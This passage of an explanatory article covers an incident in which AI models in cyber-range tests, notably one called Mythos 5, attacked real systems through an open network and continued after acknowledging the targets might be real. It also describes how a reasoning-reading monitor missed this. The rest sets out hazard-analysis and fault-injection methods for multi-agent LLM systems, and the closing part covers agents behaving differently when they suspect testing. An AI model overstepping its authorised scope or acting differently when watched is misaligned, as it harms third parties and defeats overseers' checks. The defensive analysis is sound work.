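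The revised reading fits the evidence better. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why Mythos 5 continued when it acknowledged that those systems might be real. The July reading only partly fits Opus 4.7, because the model had correctly worked out that the company was real and needed only to ask who had given permission. Independent confirmation would help, because Anthropic was assessing its own products and relied heavily on language models to grade the results.

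### Checks that would have exposed the open connection

Several inexpensive checks could have revealed the false premises before or during the runs:

- **Connection:** try to reach an outside address from every machine in the exercise, including the targets. The internal research model reached the internet through its targets.
- **Names:** search for every fictional name on the real internet before each run, because somebody may have registered it since the designers last looked.
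- **Solvability:** confirm that the target will stay available for as long as a run can last, and that the command for giving up works.
- **Shared assumptions:** have both companies write down whether the network is open, and compare the answers.
- **Traffic:** watch for outside connections while the model is working.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, since someone who read a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular puts the rate of such incidents below one in 10,000 simulations and says they usually began hundreds of turns into a run, so a quick look at the beginning would miss them.

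Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before resuming, it built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable and state which systems the model may access.

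Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a false claim about access may lead the model to treat real systems as fake. The instruction's effect may weaken over a long run, however. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of continuations when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Those reminders arrived when the model was already on a harmful course, so an instruction given at the start might work better.

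A monitor can also make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, a language model that reviews finished runs, on the record of Mythos 5's actions. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because it too accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. As with the agent that wrongly reported deleting an email, the remedy is a record that the agent does not write itself, such as a log of network connections.

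### Other developers and outside reviews

Irregular reports that models from several of its customers targeted the same real domain, but does not name the other developers. It says the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying problem and should not count as separate incidents. It also argues that the episode reveals little about any particular model, because the domain was poorly protected and most leading models could get in. That is a reasonable point about the models' abilities, but it does not show that they were equally willing to try.

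Irregular has disabled the test, and it plans to document each exercise's assumptions with its customers and recheck names before each run. The Record reported that Zack Korman, who runs a cybersecurity company, called Irregular's account "full of excuses". Irregular also plans to expand manual review, which it describes as necessary but unable to handle the volume alone. This is consistent with its earlier statement that manual review was insufficient, though The Record saw a possible contradiction.

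Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. By early November 2026, METR had published other assessments of Anthropic but apparently no findings on these incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a document Anthropic wrote in August. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of 5 November covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the investigation.

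## How designers can find the hidden premises in a system

The checks that would have exposed the open test network took little effort, but somebody first had to notice the premises they tested. Engineers have several methods for finding such premises, and a small booking system makes them easier to compare. A planner agent takes a customer's order and reserves a seat. A payment agent asks an outside payment provider to charge the card, and a notifier emails the customer.

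If the payment agent receives no reply from the provider within ten seconds, it reports a timeout, and the planner orders the charge again. The hidden premise is that a timeout means the provider made no charge, but the provider may have charged the card before its reply was lost. Suppose 2% of payments time out and half of those went through. Among 10,000 customers, 200 have a timeout, and retrying charges 100 of them twice. Other fixed rules do no better. Treating every timeout as a successful payment would let 100 customers travel free, and cancelling every such booking would leave 100 paying for nothing.

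### Checklists of common false assumptions

In the 1990s, L Peter Deutsch and other engineers at the computer company Sun Microsystems collected eight false assumptions that programmers tend to make about networks. Programmers call them the fallacies of distributed computing. Each one suggests a question about the booking system:

| False assumption | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| The network is reliable | What does the planner do if a reply never arrives? |
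| Messages arrive instantly | What if the reply arrives just after the planner has given up? |
| Bandwidth is unlimited | Does the software cut off a long order before an agent reads it? |
| The network is secure | Could an outsider send the notifier a "paid" message? |
| The layout never changes | What if the provider moves its service to a new address? |
| There is one administrator | Who tells the planner when the provider changes its rules? |
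| Sending data costs nothing | What do repeated model calls cost during an outage? |
| All parts of the network are alike | Do both agents write dates and amounts in the same way? |

These questions are more useful when asked about whole messages than about the small packets of data that a network carries. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the network underneath teams of LLM agents. They recorded no case of an agent accepting corrupted content because of corrupted packets. Duplicated packets did not produce duplicated requests either, probably because standard network software filters out both kinds of faulty packet, but retries by the agents' own software did.

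The eight fallacies do not cover agents that receive a message intact and misunderstand it. To look for such problems, a designer can use the six failure modes in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia. They are errors that spread from agent to agent, poor communication, weaknesses that similar models share, a tendency to conform, wrong beliefs about what other agents know or want, and conflicting goals. The report covers agents that one organisation controls, and it presents the six modes as a starting point, not a complete list.

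### Losses, commands and false beliefs

Checklists depend on somebody having seen a similar failure before. Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with John Knight showed that separately written programs fail together, developed a more systematic method called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It works backwards from the outcomes that people want to avoid:

1. Name the losses, such as a customer paying twice.
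2. Name the hazards, the states of the system that can lead to a loss. In the booking system, one hazard is that a charge request goes out while an earlier one may have succeeded.
3. Draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
4. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
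5. Ask what could lead an agent to do this, and write a constraint that prevents it.

Step 4 leads to the second charge, and step 5 leads to the planner's assumption about timeouts. The resulting constraint prevents the planner from ordering another charge until it has the result of the last one.

A customer can pay twice even though no part of the booking system is broken. The reply is slow, the payment agent correctly reports a timeout, and the planner follows its rule. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out that older methods such as fault tree analysis can miss hazards of this kind because they trace an accident back to parts that failed.

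Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change its own software. They found that a sound safeguard can fail by acting too late. One monitoring system they considered has a 30-minute delay, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions. They also noticed that the published rules of such companies name someone who can widen an AI system's deployment but no one who can narrow it. They based the imaginary company on public documents, so that gap may exist only in those documents.

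STPA relies heavily on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. Language models can speed up the work, but the analysis then rests on premises about the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an LLM-based tool for hazard analysis and applies STPA to it. The analysis produced 29 principles for the tool and the people who run it, each enforced at a specific point in the code.

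### Contracts between agents

Designers can also look for premises at the points where agents meet. An assume-guarantee contract, an idea from formal software design, states what a component needs from its surroundings ($A$) and what it promises in return ($G$). The component has to keep its promise only while $A$ holds. Two components fit together if

$$E\wedge G_1\Rightarrow A_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad E\wedge G_2\Rightarrow A_1,$$

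where $E$ is what the designer knows about the outside world. In other words, each component's promise, together with $E$, has to cover everything the other one needs.

Let the planner be component 1 and the payment agent component 2. The payment agent guarantees ($G_2$) that it reports "success" only after exactly one charge and "refused" only after none. The planner assumes ($A_1$) this and also that a timeout means no charge. $G_2$ doesn't cover timeouts, so it doesn't guarantee everything $A_1$ requires. The designer can find this gap by comparing $A_1$ with $G_2$ before running the system.

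Contracts that depend on each other need extra care. Suppose the planner promises to confirm the seat once the payment agent has charged the card, and the payment agent promises to charge the card once the planner has confirmed the seat. The contracts are compatible, but each agent can wait for the other forever without breaking its own.

A language model may break a contract however clearly the prompt states it, so other software has to enforce the terms. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work for an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In the paper's example, a medical appointment clashes with a meeting, and the agent reveals the nature of the appointment when it emails the user's colleagues. The paper uses steps from STPA to derive the requirements that emails must not disclose private details and that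 everyone affected must hear about a change. It then rewrites these as rules that a program can check before each tool call. Information that is private to someone other than the recipient may not flow into an email, and the agent must email every attendee immediately after each change to an event.

To test the rules, Doshi and colleagues described the agent's tools in Alloy, a language for formal models, and had a program try every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program soon found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The rules still let the agent reschedule a meeting and tell people about it. This result from a model applies to a real agent only if the real tools behave like the modelled ones and somebody has correctly labelled what is private.

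Such a search can also reveal rules that contradict each other. One cautious option in the paper is to ban emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But another rule requires the agent to email the attendees when it moves a meeting, so an agent that lists the events and then moves a meeting cannot obey both.

### Premises that may stop being true

A contract that holds at launch may fail a year later. James Dewar and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army handle this problem in long-term plans. Planners list a plan's assumptions and look for those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change substantially without it. It is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false during the plan's lifetime.

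In the booking system, the premise that the provider replies within ten seconds is load-bearing, because slower replies trigger retries. It is also vulnerable, because the provider may be overloaded before a public holiday. The premise that every customer has an email address is load-bearing for the notifier but hardly vulnerable, since customers have to enter one.

Planners then choose signposts, which are early signs that an assumption is weakening. A suitable signpost here is the share of replies that take more than eight seconds. Planners also prepare shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails. As a shaping action, the booking company could pay for a guaranteed response time. As a hedging action, it could have the planner look up a charge before repeating it.

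Designers can easily overlook that a system of LLM agents relies on each agent behaving next month as it does today. A new version of the underlying model can suddenly change that behaviour. Reid and colleagues warn that group behaviour can be highly sensitive even to a reworded prompt or an added tool, and that a designer who makes such a change is in effect testing a different agent.

### Causing failures on purpose

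Lists and diagrams show what could go wrong, but not how agents will react. Designers can find out through fault injection, which means deliberately causing the failure in a test. Chaos engineering, the systematic use of fault injection in live systems, grew out of Netflix's "Simian Army", according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). Developers of LLM agent benchmarks have been slower to adopt fault injection. Of the six earlier benchmarks the paper compares, five did not include it and one included it only partially.

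Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents with faults based on real bug reports. They collected 57,240 discussions about tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, then classified the failures and injected the same mixture into 25 tasks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still ran to the end in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and software, so a designer who monitored only whether runs finish would have missed most of the damage.

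The model with 120 billion parameters handled the faults no better than the one with 20 billion. These were the only two models tested, and both belong to OpenAI's gpt-oss family, so the result is weak evidence about larger differences in ability. The faults were also severe, since 91% were permanent once they began. Real tools probably recover more often, because people are more likely to report bugs that persist. In 12% of the runs, no fault took effect, often because the agent had not called a tool. Without those runs, the score fell by 67% instead of 60%. A fault-injection test therefore needs to record whether the fault took effect.

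Faults in messages can be even harder to notice. In a larger experiment with 100 tasks, Zhou and colleagues altered, delayed or removed messages between agents. Among the failed runs with full records, 20.7% failed silently, meaning that the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing, the figure was 76.2%. When the evidence for the final decision did not arrive at all, no failure was silent. (The test was strict. Some runs counted as failures because evidence was missing, even though the answer was right.)

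Team structure mattered much more than the model. Teams that sent the evidence to the deciding agent by two routes succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, compared with about 3% for teams with one route. The comparison favours the second route because that route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. In follow-up tests, agents could not recover the evidence when the same fault reached every route.

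The most harmful fault also varied with the task. For the teams with two routes, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software-repair tasks. Missing content caused 53.0% of shopping tasks and 100% of software-repair tasks to fail. Designers therefore cannot assume that a ranking of faults from another system applies to their own.

Other tests change the agent's surroundings. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) break several assumptions of ordinary benchmarks at once. An agent has to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door. It sees only nearby squares and misreads some of them, its moves sometimes fail, and the game changes the conditions and relocates the agent during play. Among the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best success rate was 50% on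 a 6×6 grid, 42% on 8×8 and 38% on 10×10.

Some of these failures may be bad luck. By default, a map shows only two keys, and the third has to come from a square that yields one by chance. With 50 games per grid size, small differences between models mean little. Some difficulties seemed to help when Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied them one at a time. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game relocated it every ten steps, perhaps because this showed it more of the map. Those results come from five games each, but they are a reason to test faults both separately and together.

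A failed test does not always show which premise was wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into customer-service tasks. In one such fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it has not, and the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. The agent may have ignored a record that showed the old flight, or it may not have seen that record yet. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false report and evidence against it appeared at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the report in only 17 of them.

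A rule that agents must read the record before acting might have prevented the mistake in the other 27 runs. In the 17 runs, the agent already had the evidence, so a program would have to compare the report with the record.

### The procedure applied to the booking system

A designer can combine these methods in six steps:

1. State what each agent must know, see and do.
2. Negate each item. Suppose that the information is missing, late, stale, wrong or duplicated, or that the action is only half done.
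3. Rank the results by how plausible and how harmful they are.
4. Test the worst ones by injecting the fault.
5. Monitor the premises while the system is in use.
6. Define what the system does when a premise fails.

For the booking system, step 1 gives nine items:

| Agent | Must know | Must see | Must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The order and the price limit | The result of the charge | Order one charge per booking |
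| Payment agent | The card and the amount | The provider's reply | Pass on each order once |
| Notifier | The customer's address | The final state of the booking | Send one correct email |

Six negations of nine items give 54 cases, many of which the designer can dismiss at once. For "the planner sees the result of the charge", they are:

| Negation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Missing | The reply gets lost and the planner orders a second charge |
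| Late | The reply arrives after the planner has given up the seat |
| Stale | The planner reads a status that dates from before the charge |
| Wrong | The provider reports a success but has charged nothing |
| Duplicated | Two "paid" messages arrive and the notifier sends two tickets |
| Half done | The bank has set the money aside but the provider has not collected it |

To rank them, suppose a double charge costs $20 to correct and a duplicate email costs $0.10 in resolving the confusion. If 100 of every 10,000 bookings are charged twice, correcting them costs $2,000. Duplicate emails would cost $1,000 even if all 10,000 customers received one. Silent failures should rank higher than these sums suggest, because they continue until somebody notices them.

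To test how the system handles a missing reply, a designer can let the provider charge a test card and then discard its reply. Every such run produces a double charge. Only 1% of ordinary test bookings would, so a designer who ran 50 of them would have a 61% chance of seeing no double charge.

The usual fix is a unique request key. Before the first request, the program creates a key for the charge and stores it, then attaches it to that request and every retry. The provider records each key with the result of the charge, and if it receives a key again, it returns the earlier result without charging the card.

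This repair also has premises. The planner must reuse the key, and the provider must recognise it. If a language model wrote the requests and invented a new key for one retry in ten, about ten customers in 10,000 would still pay twice, so an ordinary program should create the key. If the provider deletes keys after 24 hours, a retry after a weekend outage causes a second charge. The key must also identify the purchase, not just the customer and the date, or somebody who books two trips in a day will pay for only one. The designer should add these premises to the list and negate each one in turn.

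Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the same kind of repair on agents that update tickets, alerts and case records. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. When Xu dropped or delayed the reply to a completed action, simple retries repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. Retries with a stable key that the receiving system honoured caused no repeats. The other 34 simple retries did no harm because those actions required the record to be in a particular state, which the first attempt had already changed. An instruction such as "Charge this booking if it is unpaid" would protect customers in the same way.

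Preventing a second charge does not by itself show the planner whether the first one succeeded. One version of Xu's software had the key but did not check the receiving system's records after a failure. It never repeated an action, but in every recorded trial it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full version checked the records and determined the outcome every time. However, it handled only about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made its evidence log fail. The paper is a preprint by a single author who tested only his own software, but the distinction between avoiding duplicates and knowing the outcome applies to any booking system.

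The company can compare the provider's list of charges with its own list of bookings every night, which reveals double charges even if every agent reports success. The company can also monitor the number of timeouts. If 10,000 bookings a day normally produce about 200 timeouts, more than 250 in a day would be very unlikely to occur by chance, so the company should investigate.

The fallback covers payments whose result is still unknown after, say, 15 minutes. The planner stops retrying and keeps the seat, the notifier tells the customer that the company is checking the payment, and an employee looks it up. The fallback works only if the airline holds the seat long enough and an employee is available, so the company needs to test it too.

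### What clean tests prove

Suppose the repaired system then completes 300 independent test bookings without a failure. Its true failure rate $p$ may still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx1\%.$$

The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That allows up to 100 failures in 10,000 bookings, as many as the double charges that prompted the repair. After $n$ clean runs the limit is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about 30,000 clean runs to show that fewer than one booking in 10,000 fails. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

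The calculation requires independent runs that resemble real use. If the 300 runs repeat ten scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario alone decides whether the system fails, the designer has only ten independent observations. Ten clean results show only that the failure rate is below 26%. Xu's 100 trials with lost or late replies came from only 12 cases. If the trials are treated as independent, the probability that chance would produce the difference between the simplest and the full version is about 10⁻¹⁹. Counted by case, the probability is about 0.8%, and even that assumes that the cases are independent.

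Test bookings may also be easier than real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If there were no failures, the product is zero whatever the factor, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement, but with a factor of three, 300 runs without a failure support a claim that the real failure rate is at most 3%.

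They also recommend introducing the system in stages, with the risk of real harm increasing at each one: simulations, an isolated copy of the system, a small pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. A pilot can be misleading because staff usually supervise it more closely than the finished system and may quietly correct mistakes that nobody will catch later.

### What the procedure can miss

Designers can't negate a premise until someone has written it down. Two analysts who work separately can estimate how many premises they have both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 20 premises, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first analyst found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If the first analyst found two thirds of all the premises, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different premises, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes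 that the analysts tend to miss different premises. Two copies of one language model would probably find and miss the same ones, which would make the estimate too low.

Faults may also occur together. The 54 cases in the booking example form 1,431 pairs, too many to test, so designers usually test faults one at a time. Suppose the planner's database fails to store the request key in 0.5% of bookings, and 2% of payments time out. If these faults are independent, both affect one booking in 10,000. If an overloaded data centre can cause both, and the database fails in one of every ten timeouts, both affect 20 bookings in 10,000. Looking for shared causes, such as a common server, supplier or model, is therefore more productive than working through all the pairs.

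Failures that share a cause can also overwhelm the fallback. An employee who can check 20 payments an hour needs ten hours for a normal day's 200 timeouts. If the provider is down for one hour and every payment times out, about 417 more cases arrive in that hour and take another 21 hours to check. By then, some of the seat reservations may have expired.

One false premise can also undermine the methods for dealing with others. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, examines premises that researchers on advanced AI inherit from ordinary engineering, including that the problem has known limits and that people can safely try again after a failure. If people don't know how much damage a system could do, they can't be sure of getting a second attempt. The procedure for the booking system also relies on trial and error, which is reasonable when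 the worst outcome is a refund but would be a poor way to test whether an agent might delete the company's only copy of its records.

Finally, a test assumes that agents behave in it as they do in real use. A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than usual, or less careful if it believes its actions have no real effects, as in the incidents with the open test network. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and handles every timeout in them correctly, but mishandles 10% of timeouts in the remaining tests and in real use. Its measured failure rate will be 2%, while customers experience 10%.

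More realistic tests help, but a designer cannot easily tell whether they are realistic enough. A better check is to compare how the agent handles injected faults with how it handles natural ones. The booking system has about 200 real timeouts in every 10,000 bookings, and the agent has no reason to take those for a test. If it mishandles about 20 of them but only 4 of 200 injected ones, the tests are not measuring its ordinary behaviour. This comparison is not available for faults that occur naturally too rarely to give a useful sample.
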